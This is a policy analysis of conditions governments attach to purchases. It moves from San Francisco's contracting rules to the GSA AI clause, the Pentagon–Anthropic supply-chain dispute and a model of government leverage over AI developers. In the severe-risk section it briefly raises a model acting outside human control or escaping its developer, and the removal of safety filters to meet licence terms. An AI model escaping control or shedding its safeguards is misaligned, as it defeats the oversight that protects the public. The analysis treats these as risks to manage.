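The dispute over Chapter 12X led Supervisor Rafael Mandelman to ask what San Francisco's other conditions were costing. In reply, the Office of the City Administrator's *Improving the Process for Chapter 21 Low-value Procurements* (2024) described rules that the city had added one at a time. The city's standard contract terms ran to about 31 pages, compared with 5 to 20 in some other places, and the rules began to apply at different contract values.

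| Condition | Applied from | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Equal benefits for domestic partners | $5,000 | Year |
| Limits on using applicants' past salaries | $10,000 | Year |
| Sweatfree clothing and textiles | $25,000 | Contract |
| Subcontracting to local firms, professional services | $100,000 | Contract |
| Local hiring programme, construction | $350,000 | Contract |

Conditions that are cheap individually can together be too expensive for a small firm. Suppose a supplier needs $400 of staff time to deal with each condition, whatever the size of the contract. The city's contracts of $200,000 or less had an average value of about $61,000. One condition would cost 0.7% of a contract that size, and 15 would cost 10%, which is more than the profit of a small firm with an 8% margin. On the average larger contract, worth about $4.9 million, 15 conditions would cost only 0.1%.

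A city that reviews its conditions separately could therefore find each one reasonable and still drive small firms away. Repealing a single condition would help little for the same reason. The reformers' best argument was for exempting small contracts from many conditions at once. These are most of the city's contracts but very little of its spending, so the city could remove a lot of paperwork while keeping its conditions on nearly all the money.

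This reasoning applies more to paperwork than to what a condition requires. Paying garment workers a higher wage costs more on a large order than on a small one, so this cost does not shrink as a share of the contract.

How much losing a bidder raises the price depends on how many bidders remain. The San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst's *Performance Audit of the Procurement of Public Works Contracts Under Chapter 6* (2026) reproduces figures prepared for the city's capital planners. These put the winning price at 25% to 50% above the engineers' estimate when there is one bid, 10% to 25% above when there are two or three, and 10% to 25% below when there are eight to ten. The lack of bidders may not fully explain the higher prices, because a difficult project can both put off bidders and cost more than the engineers expected.

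### Why so few firms bid

In the 2023 fiscal year, about 46% of the solicitations issued by San Francisco's Office of Contract Administration drew one response or none. When the city's Board of Supervisors announced the 2025 reform, it applied this figure to all city solicitations, although the figure covers only that office. Nearly all of that fiscal year came before the repeal of Chapter 12X, so the figure cannot show whether the repeal helped.

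Supervisor Matt Dorsey, in *The EBO accomplished its mission 10 years ago*, blames the social conditions the city puts on contracts, above all the Equal Benefits Ordinance of 1996, which requires contractors to give employees' domestic partners the same benefits as spouses. Dorsey notes that only 45% of large American businesses offered domestic-partner benefits in 2023 and concludes that the city shuts out the rest. But a firm can start offering the benefits to win a contract. If it tried and could not, the ordinance let it pay employees the equivalent in cash.

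The general contracting process also seems to put firms off. A contract takes between 8.5 months and 1.5 years to complete, according to *Purchasing Power* (2025), a report by the local policy group SPUR. *How San Francisco Can Improve Public Services and Lower Costs* (Neditch, 2025), by the same author, adds that officials reuse over-detailed descriptions of the work year after year. SPUR was already calling for a better process in *Fixing San Francisco's Contracting Process* (2005), published two months before the sweatfree ordinance and 11 years before Chapter 12X.

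Construction contracts are useful evidence because the departments that award them apply many of the same social conditions. In the three fiscal years to mid-2024, 26% of the parks department's contracts drew a single bid, compared with 11% at the airport, 7% at Public Works and 5% at the port. The transport agency reported none. These differences suggest that the type of work and the way each department runs its tenders also matter. Half of the airport's eight single-bid contracts were for specialised work, such as soundproofing private homes. The departments' shares are not comparable with the 46% because they leave out solicitations that drew no bids.

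Competition has also fallen in San Diego, which had no such boycott. The city's *Assessment of the City's Current Construction Bid Environment* (2025) found that bids per construction contract fell from 4.5 in fiscal year 2017 to 3.1 in 2025.

San Francisco has cut paperwork without dropping a condition. In August 2023 a supplier needed 3 to 15 hours to show that it complied with the equal-benefits rule, according to the San Francisco Office of the City Administrator's *LBEAC Director’s Report* (2026). A year later it needed 1 to 5 hours, although the reform had not yet changed the rule. Early results from a new form in 2026 put the time at under ten minutes.

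Paperwork and delay probably explain more of the problem than any one social condition, at least for small contracts, but the city has not tested this. It could ask firms why they did not bid, as its transport agency already does when competition is weak. It could also check whether bids have increased more on contracts below $230,000, which the reform exempted from several conditions, than on larger ones. Comparing only current bids above and below that amount would not isolate the effect of the exemptions, because the city also uses a less formal bidding procedure for the smaller contracts.

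### The fight over the 2025 reform

Mandelman introduced his reform in February 2025. Its supporters argued in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 192-25* (2025) that the city's contracting conditions were "rarely, if ever, repealed or even reviewed for effectiveness or cost". The new law repealed the city's rules on doing business with Burma, 25 years after the Supreme Court struck down a similar Massachusetts law. It narrowed a condition based on the MacBride Principles, which concern fair employment for Catholics in Northern Ireland. It also removed rules on contractors' use of job applicants' salary and criminal histories, as part of an effort to eliminate rules that were unused or duplicated state law.

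Labour advocates objected most to the plan to abolish the city's sweatfree advisory group. According to the Sweatfree Procurement Advisory Group's *Minutes from June 25, 2025, meeting* (2025), members replied that abolishing the group would save almost nothing because they were unpaid and used little staff time. They credited the group with helping to set up shared monitoring with Los Angeles. They also argued that brands accept monitoring to protect their reputations, which would suffer if reporters found the city buying from sweatshops.

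One member suggested a better way to attract bidders, by changing contract terms that don't protect workers, such as the demand for a shop or customised clothes. Mandelman thought the labour enforcement office could do the group's work, perhaps with one seat for sweatfree interests on a wider procurement body.

On 15 July the supervisors voted 6 to 5 to send the bill back to committee, after one of them read a letter from a former head of the San Francisco Labor Council. Mission Local reported that the swing vote appeared to be Joel Engardio, who had backed the bill in committee less than a week earlier. It also said that the group's cost was negligible and that it had essentially no power. The supervisors unanimously passed an amended version of the bill in October.

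The advocates kept what they had most clearly asked for, the advisory group and the wage floor. According to the Sweatfree Procurement Advisory Group's *Minutes from September 11, 2025, meeting* (2025), one member named the loss of these as the bill's two biggest threats to the ordinance. The public list of factories and the preference for the most compliant bidder were lost, though they probably did more than the group to expose bad factories and reward better suppliers.

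The Commission Streamlining Task Force (2026) then reviewed the city's boards separately and recommended keeping the group with a modified structure. The task force also wanted three-year expiry dates for most advisory bodies, so the group may soon have to justify its existence again.

### The federal revocations

President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the equal-employment order, on 21 January 2025. Contractors no longer had to write affirmative action plans for women and ethnic minorities, although they could follow the old rules for another 90 days. Two acts of Congress from the 1970s still required contractors to take affirmative action for disabled people and certain veterans. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 still barred most employers from discriminating, whether or not they sold to the government.

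Trump's order also told agencies to make contractors certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate federal anti-discrimination law. A false certificate could expose a company to triple damages, so a firm that had built its hiring around the old condition might have to ask its lawyers whether its hiring practices met the new one.

A day earlier, Trump had revoked President Biden's 2021 order on federal sustainability, which set goals of buying only zero-emission vehicles by 2035 and cutting net emissions from federal procurement to zero by 2050. But agencies still had to buy products with recycled content, because Congress had required it in the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976. Other statutes required them to buy energy-efficient products and goods made from plants.

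In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to rewrite the federal procurement rules and keep only what a statute required or the system otherwise needed. Whether a statute required a condition therefore became one of the main tests for keeping it.

### What helps a condition last

A condition is more likely to last if more people have to agree to end it. A president can revoke an executive order alone, while repealing a San Francisco ordinance normally takes six of the 11 supervisors and the mayor's signature. Repealing a federal statute takes both houses of Congress and usually the president. But officials can neglect a statute, so a condition may have little effect even if it is never repealed.

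The equal-employment order lasted almost 60 years without statutory backing, partly because it had organised defenders. In the mid-1980s, Reagan administration officials drafted an order to weaken it, but dropped the plan after civil-rights groups, members of Congress and the National Association of Manufacturers objected. Large companies had already built their personnel systems around the order. A supplier that has paid to comply with a condition may prefer to keep it, since rivals would have to meet it too. A member of San Francisco's advisory group similarly argued that weaker sweatfree rules could harm Banner, the city's uniform dealer.

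Chapter 12X had no such defenders. Its author gave up on it, and the head of the city's Human Rights Commission said the chapter had made it harder to support the communities it was meant to help. The equal-benefits rule has identifiable beneficiaries, including unmarried elderly and heterosexual couples. The city has kept the rule for larger contracts, and it is harder to attack as a burden because the form takes ten minutes.

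Evidence that a condition works offers only limited protection against repeal. The lack of results hurt Chapter 12X because its critics objected to paying for a policy that did nothing. But Trump objected to affirmative action in principle, so proof that it had raised Black employment probably would not have changed his mind.

San Francisco now requires its City Administrator to analyse proposed laws that could materially affect procurement, normally within 60 days. The analysis must consider factors such as the effects on city operations and suppliers, but the listed factors do not include whether a proposed condition would achieve its aim. The supervisors could therefore receive a careful analysis of the condition's burdens without a comparable analysis of its benefits.

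## What governments now require when they buy AI

Most of the conditions governments attach to AI purchases date from 2025 or 2026, which is too recent for the kind of study economists made of the equal-employment order. For now, the evidence is mostly the wording of the conditions and the arguments buyers and suppliers had over it.

The most detailed wording comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other US federal agencies can order from. Its clause covers large language models (LLMs), such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, which generate text in reply to a request.

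### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and planned to add it that spring to the Multiple Award Schedule, its standing contracts with commercial suppliers. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic over the military use of Claude.

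After contractors objected, GSA published a second draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The draft received more than 75 comments over the summer, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA released the final wording at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October.

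| | March draft | June draft | In force since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, except those built into common products such as word processors | LLMs, and tools in which an LLM is a material feature |
| Other firms bound | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Four types of firm, each with its own duties | Subcontractors that handle government data |
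| Answers | "Commercial efforts" to be truthful and neutral | A stricter duty of neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Government may suspend use | Until problems are fixed | Until problems are fixed | At any time |
| Cost of removing the AI after termination for cause | No cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The March draft of the clause would have applied to a consultancy that used a chatbot to write a report for an agency. The final version narrowed the scope by exempting a contractor's internal tools unless the government has access to them or the contracting officer says otherwise. It also widened the scope by expressly including document and productivity tools. The June draft had left out AI built into a word processor, as Parker Poe (2026) explained.

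GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Like the equal-employment order, the clause could therefore be removed as easily as it was introduced.

### Government data and the firms that handle it

Data protection takes up more of the March draft than any other subject. The government would own everything its staff typed into the system, everything the system produced, and any version of the model customised for the government. The supplier would keep its underlying model. It could not train models on government data or use the data for advertising, and it would have to log each time its employees looked at the data. When the contract ended, it would have to delete the data and certify the deletion in writing.

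The final version adds a category called "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. For instance, one question about the cranes at a foreign port reveals little, but 500 such questions from one military office in a week could expose a plan. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test at a GSA hearing in July, and the final wording clearly resembles hers.

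GSA had more trouble deciding which companies the clause should bind. Agencies often buy AI through a chain of firms, such as a reseller selling a chatbot that a second company runs on a third company's model. The March draft made the reseller responsible for everyone in the chain, even firms with which it had no contract. The June draft gave developers, operators, integrators and service providers separate duties, but it still left contractors answerable for firms that "may not even know they are supporting a federal contract", according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, said that passing the clause's requirements down the chain was unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

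Nvidia, which makes AI chips and models, proposed a simpler rule: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely adopted it. Subcontractors must now follow the clause only if they process, transmit or otherwise handle government data, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

This is sensible for protecting data, because a developer that never receives government data cannot leak it. It works less well for safety. If a cloud company hosts the model and its developer never sees the government's data, the developer seems to fall outside the flow-down, even though it trained the model, tested it and decided what the model should refuse to do. The main contractor still has duties concerning the model's behaviour, but it may know little more than the agency does about how the model was made.

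### Tests, notices and penalties

The government reserves the right to run automated tests on the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Under the March draft, it could test at any time and keep its questions secret, and the contractor had to provide the software connection for the tests. Secret questions make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass. This is better access than San Francisco's monitor had to clothing factories, which could lock their gates or coach their workers. But GSA does not require any agency to run such tests.

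One of the two kinds of notice contractors must give is due within 72 hours. The March version required it for a confirmed or suspected security incident, such as a hacker reaching government data. The contractor had to report the incident to the federal cybersecurity agency and then send daily updates. The final version, as Wiley describes it, also gives the contractor 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause itself.

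The second notice covers changes to the model. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that increases bias, makes answers less truthful, or "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". Guardrails are measures that stop a model from doing certain things, such as helping a user write malicious software. In the March draft, the seven days began when the effect of the change was discovered. If a developer updated its model on 1 May and learned on 20 May that the new version helped users write malicious software more often, the agency would hear by 27 May, almost four weeks after the update.

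Such a notice is useful, but a contractor has nothing to report unless someone measures the guardrails before and after each update. The anti-trafficking rules avoid this problem, at least on paper, by requiring contractors to do due diligence before they certify that they know of no abuse. The seven-day notice also gives the government no right to stop the update. An agency that dislikes the new version can suspend its own use, but other customers can keep using it.

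A contractor whose contract is terminated for cause may have to pay for removing its system. The March draft set no limit on this charge, but imposed it only when a contract was terminated for breaching the neutrality principles. The June draft added a cap and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Under the final version, an agency that spends $800,000 removing a system it bought with a $2 million order can recover no more than $500,000.

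San Francisco's clothing suppliers owe a 20% charge on goods made in violation, whether or not the city lost money. The AI contractor, by contrast, pays only actual costs, up to the 25% cap. If the agency can switch to another model in an afternoon, the contractor owes almost nothing, however serious the breach. The threat of suspension probably matters more to a large AI company, and GSA strengthened it by letting the government suspend at any time, without having to cite a performance problem.

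### Neutral answers

The neutrality rules began with *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The order requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

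White House memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, requires agencies to make compliance with the principles a contract term. They must also obtain basic documents about each model, including its acceptable-use policy and a model or system card, in which the developer describes the model and how it was tested.

The executive order imposes a product condition. It says the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private marketplace but may decide what it buys for itself, which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Boston Harbor*. A developer could comply by changing only the instructions for its government version. If it changed the model's training instead, the change would affect all its customers.

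Contractors' main complaint was that they could not promise the neutrality of other companies' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that many contractors do not own the models they supply. Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Palantir also criticised the June draft, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

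The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, worried more about political pressure. In April it had joined other groups in a comment on the first draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another digital-rights group, posted the comment as *GSAR 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). CDT and EFF raised the neutrality principles again in the summer. A rule against ideological answers gives officials a way to punish a supplier whose model produces answers they dislike, because the officials decide what counts as ideological.

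GSA then removed most of this language. The final clause requires reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective, and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT says the final form leaves less opportunity for "political weaponization", though an administration could still interpret "objectivity" to suit its agenda. In the same article, Tillipman expresses relief at the changes and thinks they reflect how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. GSA could not abandon it entirely because the executive order still binds the agency.

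Other critics were less satisfied. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supports testing models for bias but finds the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" alarming because nobody knows what the phrase means. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought the clause could still keep some technology companies out of the public market. GSA replied that it had listened, reduced duplicate paperwork and made the terms more commercially workable. The record mostly supports this, since the final text includes several of the critics' proposals.

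### California and the European Union

In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which gave state officials 120 days to recommend certifications for AI suppliers but imposed no immediate conditions on them. In the certifications, companies would attest to and explain their policies and safeguards on harmful bias, civil rights violations, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. This is closer to a firm-wide condition than anything in the GSA clause, because a company's policies normally apply to all its customers.

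The order also responds to the federal government's treatment of Anthropic. It requires California's information-security chief to review federal decisions that label a company a supply-chain risk, so that state agencies can keep buying from the company if the state finds the label unjustified.

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI are voluntary terms that a public buyer can attach to an ordinary contract. A network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. One version covers systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a shorter one covers other systems. The high-risk version turns the Act's requirements into contract terms on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and lets the buyer audit whether the supplier complies.

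These conditions apply to the product being bought, because they must be linked to the subject matter of the contract. A city that buys software to rank applications for social housing can demand records of how that software was tested.

"High-risk" here describes what a system is used for. Software that ranks housing applicants can be high-risk even if it is simple, because a mistake could leave a family without a home. A far more capable model that helps officials draft letters is normally not high-risk. The AI Act places separate duties on developers whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale. Those duties apply to every such developer in the EU market, whether or not a government buys the model, and the model contract clauses do not cover them.

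### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Its terms of use restricted what the military could do with Claude, and in early 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove those restrictions. Here the supplier set conditions on the buyer's conduct, the reverse of nearly all the older schemes.

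Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered personal data into a picture of someone's life. He said the company could not in good conscience accept the Pentagon's terms.

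The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have made little practical difference to it. It objected to a company deciding how the military could use a tool it had bought. Officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods. Amodei pointed out that the two threats implied Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

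On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Hegseth said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. That would have been an unusually broad firm-wide condition, because a company that makes tyres for army trucks could not have used Claude in its accounts department. The formal designation was narrower and covered the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon.

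Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed.

| | California case | Washington, D.C., case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law on defence procurement | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | March: judge blocks the designation for the time being | April: court declines to block it |
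| Main ruling | August: designation unlawful | September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In August the California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the label was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

The appeals court in Washington decided the other case on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The courts may have differed partly because of the statutes' wording, since an American company that refuses a contract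 term is hard to call an "adversary" but is certainly a "person".

The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review. The judges delayed the ruling's effect, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Unless another court overturns the ruling, Anthropic's victory in California will not allow it to return to military work. On the civilian side, Anthropic's discount agreement with GSA was due to expire at the end of September, according to Robles's *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (2026).

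The majority's reasoning could affect safety conditions, meaning procurement conditions intended to reduce the risk of severe harm from an AI model. A developer that keeps the ability to restrict its model can use it to stop dangerous misuse, but also to block uses that the government considers lawful and necessary. The court accepted that the government may treat this ability as a security risk. A supplier might therefore hesitate to promise one agency strict limits on its model if another agency could hold those limits against it.

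### Contracts instead of laws

Tillipman argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, that contracts are a poor substitute for legislation. Congress would debate a statute on military surveillance in public, and the statute would bind every agency and supplier. A contract, often signed in private, binds only its two parties, and its protections can disappear when one of them finds another partner.

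The Pentagon dispute supports her argument. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract protected its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Whether an American has any protection from AI surveillance beyond existing law could therefore depend on which company's model an analyst uses. In secret military work, the supplier may also be unable to check whether the buyer keeps its promises.

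Anthropic could answer that a contract was the only protection available when Congress had not acted. The Pentagon also appealed to the law, since it wanted elected officials and existing statutes to set the limits rather than a company's managers. Anthropic, the Pentagon and Tillipman would probably all accept a clear statute, but they disagree about who should decide until there is one. Tillipman's argument is strongest for questions such as surveillance, where the people at risk are not parties to the contract. It is weaker for ordinary purchasing questions, such as who may read the government's data, and her own proposal on that subject ended up in the GSA clause.

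### Requirements that bear on severe risk

None of the four sets of conditions was written mainly to address severe risks from frontier models. These risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out large cyberattacks, or acting outside human control.

| | Applies to | Main concern | What bears on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Product | Government data, accuracy, foreign control | Notice of weaker guardrails, right to test safety |
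| M-26-04 | Product | Truthfulness and neutrality | Model or system cards, which may report safety tests |
| California's order | Mostly the firm | Illegal content, bias, civil rights | Nothing specific |
| EU model clauses | Product | People affected by a particular use | General duties on risk and cybersecurity |

The seven-day notice is the most relevant, because it is the only one that responds to a model becoming less safe. But it falls far short of a safety standard, because no notice is required for a model that had weak guardrails from the start, or for one that becomes much better at designing viruses while its guardrails stay the same. The right to test could reveal both problems if an agency's tests covered dangerous abilities.

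Frontier developers often use system cards to report whether a new model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so an agency that collects the card may receive this information without asking for it. But the March draft required only existing documents, so a developer that had never run such tests would not have had to run them.

The March draft could even have weakened protection against severe harm. It required a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". No law obliges a developer to block detailed questions about making a virus more contagious, so blocking them is arguably discretionary, and a government laboratory might have a lawful reason to ask. The draft exempted suppliers from retraining their models, so refusals learned in training could have stayed. But a developer might have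 had to switch off the separate filters that catch dangerous requests the model would otherwise answer.

GSA's March draft required a licence for any lawful purpose, and notice within seven days if guardrails became weaker. A supplier that turned off a filter to comply with the licence could have had to report the change. GSA dropped the any-lawful-purpose licence in June, Crowell & Moring reports, and the contractors' association PSC welcomed the narrower licence.

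All these requirements also apply only once a government buys a model. Some of the worst outcomes could happen earlier, for instance if thieves copied a model from its developer's computers, or if the developer lost control of a model it was using only for its own research. The GSA clause protects the government's data from theft but not the model. It does not require a developer to test a model before using it internally, and the government cannot suspend a model it has not bought.

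## How much leverage a government has over a frontier AI developer

When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude, the company refused and lost the business. A developer could also refuse a government that wanted stricter safety measures. In the model of the supplier's choice, a firm accepts a condition only if the contract earns it more than complying costs, so the government's leverage depends largely on how much it buys.

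### Federal spending and developers' revenue

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its amended stock-market filing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), which is a rate of $68 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The OpenAI figure is less reliable because companies usually produce such figures by extending the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a day over a full year, and OpenAI would not explain its method. Earlier reports had put the figure about $20 billion higher (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

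Federal AI contracts look large beside these sums only if one counts money that the government may never spend. Dawson, Denford and Desouza's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts the potential value of the contracts at $91.8 billion. The government would reach that ceiling only if agencies placed every order the contracts allow. It had obligated, or committed to pay, $7.2 billion, about 8% of the ceiling. Even that figure spans more than a year, because the underlying study, Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, covers contracts from September 2023 to March 2026.

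Potential contract value is easily confused with actual spending. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, describe $90 billion as the Defense Department's "contract spending", although their other summary shows that this is potential value. Totals also depend on what an analyst counts as AI. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) found $5.6 billion of obligations over three years, while Dawson and colleagues' figure for 2024 was $675 million.

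Most of the money does not go directly to frontier developers. The largest vendors by contract value include Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton, which build systems for agencies. Some of what they receive reaches developers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that the Defense Department reportedly used Claude through a Palantir contract. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had received the whole $7.2 billion in a single year, it would have been only about 6% of their combined revenue.

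Government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That figure may leave out sales through firms such as Palantir. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract had a ceiling of $200 million, which would be 0.3% of $68 billion even if the Pentagon had paid all of it in one year.

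### The share at which complying pays

A clothing factory can make a city's shirts on a separate production line. A developer usually trains one model and sells it to everyone, so a condition on training raises its costs for all its customers, while the government contract brings in profit only on the government's share of sales. Let

- R be the developer's total revenue in a year,
- s the government's share of that revenue,
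- m the profit margin on government sales, and
- c the cost of the safety measure as a share of total revenue.

The contract earns the developer m × s × R, and the measure costs c × R. Complying pays if the first is larger, so the break-even share is

s = c ÷ m

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the break-even share, with R at $68 billion and m at 15%, the company's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue that quarter on computing and infrastructure. This covers running models for customers as well as training them, so the estimate assumes that training alone costs 30% of revenue. A measure that makes all training 5% more expensive would then cost 1.5% of revenue, or $1.02 billion a year. The break-even share is 1.5% ÷ 15% = 10%, or $6.8 billion of government sales.

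| Safety measure | Cost per year | Break-even share at a 15% margin | At a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million of extra testing | $20 million | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Training costs 0.5% more | $102 million | 1% | 0.3% |
| Training costs 5% more | $1.02 billion | 10% | 3% |
| Training costs 20% more | $4.08 billion | 40% | 12% |

The 15% margin is probably too low for estimating what the developer would lose with the contract. It excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, but it deducts training costs, which the developer would have to pay even without the government. The lost profit could therefore be closer to 50% of the contract's revenue. If the government provides 1% of the developer's revenue, accepting the 5% measure would still lose the developer money, even if government sales cost nothing to serve, because the measure costs 1.5% of revenue. The cheaper measures in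 the table could be worth accepting.

A measure that delays a new model can cost a developer more than one that raises its expenses. If government sales and other sales have the same margin, complying pays only if the government's share of sales is larger than the share lost to the delay. Anthropic's average monthly revenue rose by about $1.8 billion between the second and third quarters, or $0.6 billion each month. If a one-month delay to a model held back all of that growth by a month, the company would sell about $7.2 billion less over a year, roughly 11% of $68 billion. The true loss would be smaller, since some of the growth comes from new customers for existing models.

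These sums are based on three assumptions: the developer would lose only its government sales by refusing the condition, the measure brings it no other benefit, and the government would detect any breach. If the chance of detection were 50%, the developer would spend $1.02 billion on complying only if it expected to lose more than $2.04 billion when caught. That loss is three times what a 1% customer pays it in a year, so the developer might well sign and not comply.

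### What the revenue share leaves out

Government work can attract other customers, so a developer that loses it can lose some of them too. Anthropic's executives described this risk in court statements in March 2026, summarised in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. They expected to lose more than $150 million a year from Defense Department contracts, but thought the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions". One financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers had asked how the dispute would affect them.

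If refusing a condition cost Anthropic $2 billion of other sales as well as the 1% of its revenue that comes from the government, about 4% of its revenue would be at stake. At a 15% margin, avoiding that loss would justify a measure that made training 2% more expensive, compared with 0.5% if only the government's purchases were at stake.

The executives had a reason to emphasise the harm, because they were asking judges to stop it. Anthropic's revenue also grew from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third, so any loss was too small to show in the total. Their fears may still have been justified, since a court blocked part of the government's action in March and revenue might have grown faster without the action. In October the company was still warning investors that customers might delay or forgo purchases, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human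 extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

An ordinary buying condition is unlikely to have the same effect, because the government told its contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic. That is much more alarming to a bank or a software company than an agency's decision to buy from someone else.

Developers may also value access to classified work beyond the revenue it brings now, because it can give them influence over how the military uses AI and a head start on later contracts. Anthropic's head of public-sector sales said in March that the company had projected government business worth several billion dollars a year within five years. But the government's leverage grows only if its purchases grow faster than everyone else's. If a developer's government sales rose from $0.5 billion to $3 billion while its total revenue rose from $68 billion to $408 billion, the government's share would stay at about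 0.7%.

Several governments could increase their leverage by coordinating their purchases. A firm-wide measure costs the developer the same whether one government or ten require it, but each additional contract adds profit. At a 50% margin, contracts with three governments, each worth 1% of the developer's revenue, could together justify the measure that makes training 5% more expensive. At a 15% margin, it would take ten such governments, and few countries are likely to buy as much as the United States. The governments would need to set the same requirement and accept the same evidence, as Dutch public bodies do when they accept the same CO2 Performance Ladder certificate, but they would not have to sign a joint contract.

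A group of governments that set the same condition on their AI purchases would be hard to keep together. A government outside the group could buy the same safer model without having risked anything, and a member might leave if a developer that refused the condition released a much better model. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value of US federal AI contracts, so a pool that included only the civilian agencies would add little leverage.

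Large business customers might be more useful partners. Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, according to the investor-research company Sacra, so on average each brings in at least five times as much as all government agencies together. In the uniform trade, brands such as Cintas had more power over factories than San Francisco did. A condition on government AI purchases might likewise achieve more if a few large companies adopted it too.

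### What weakens the government's position

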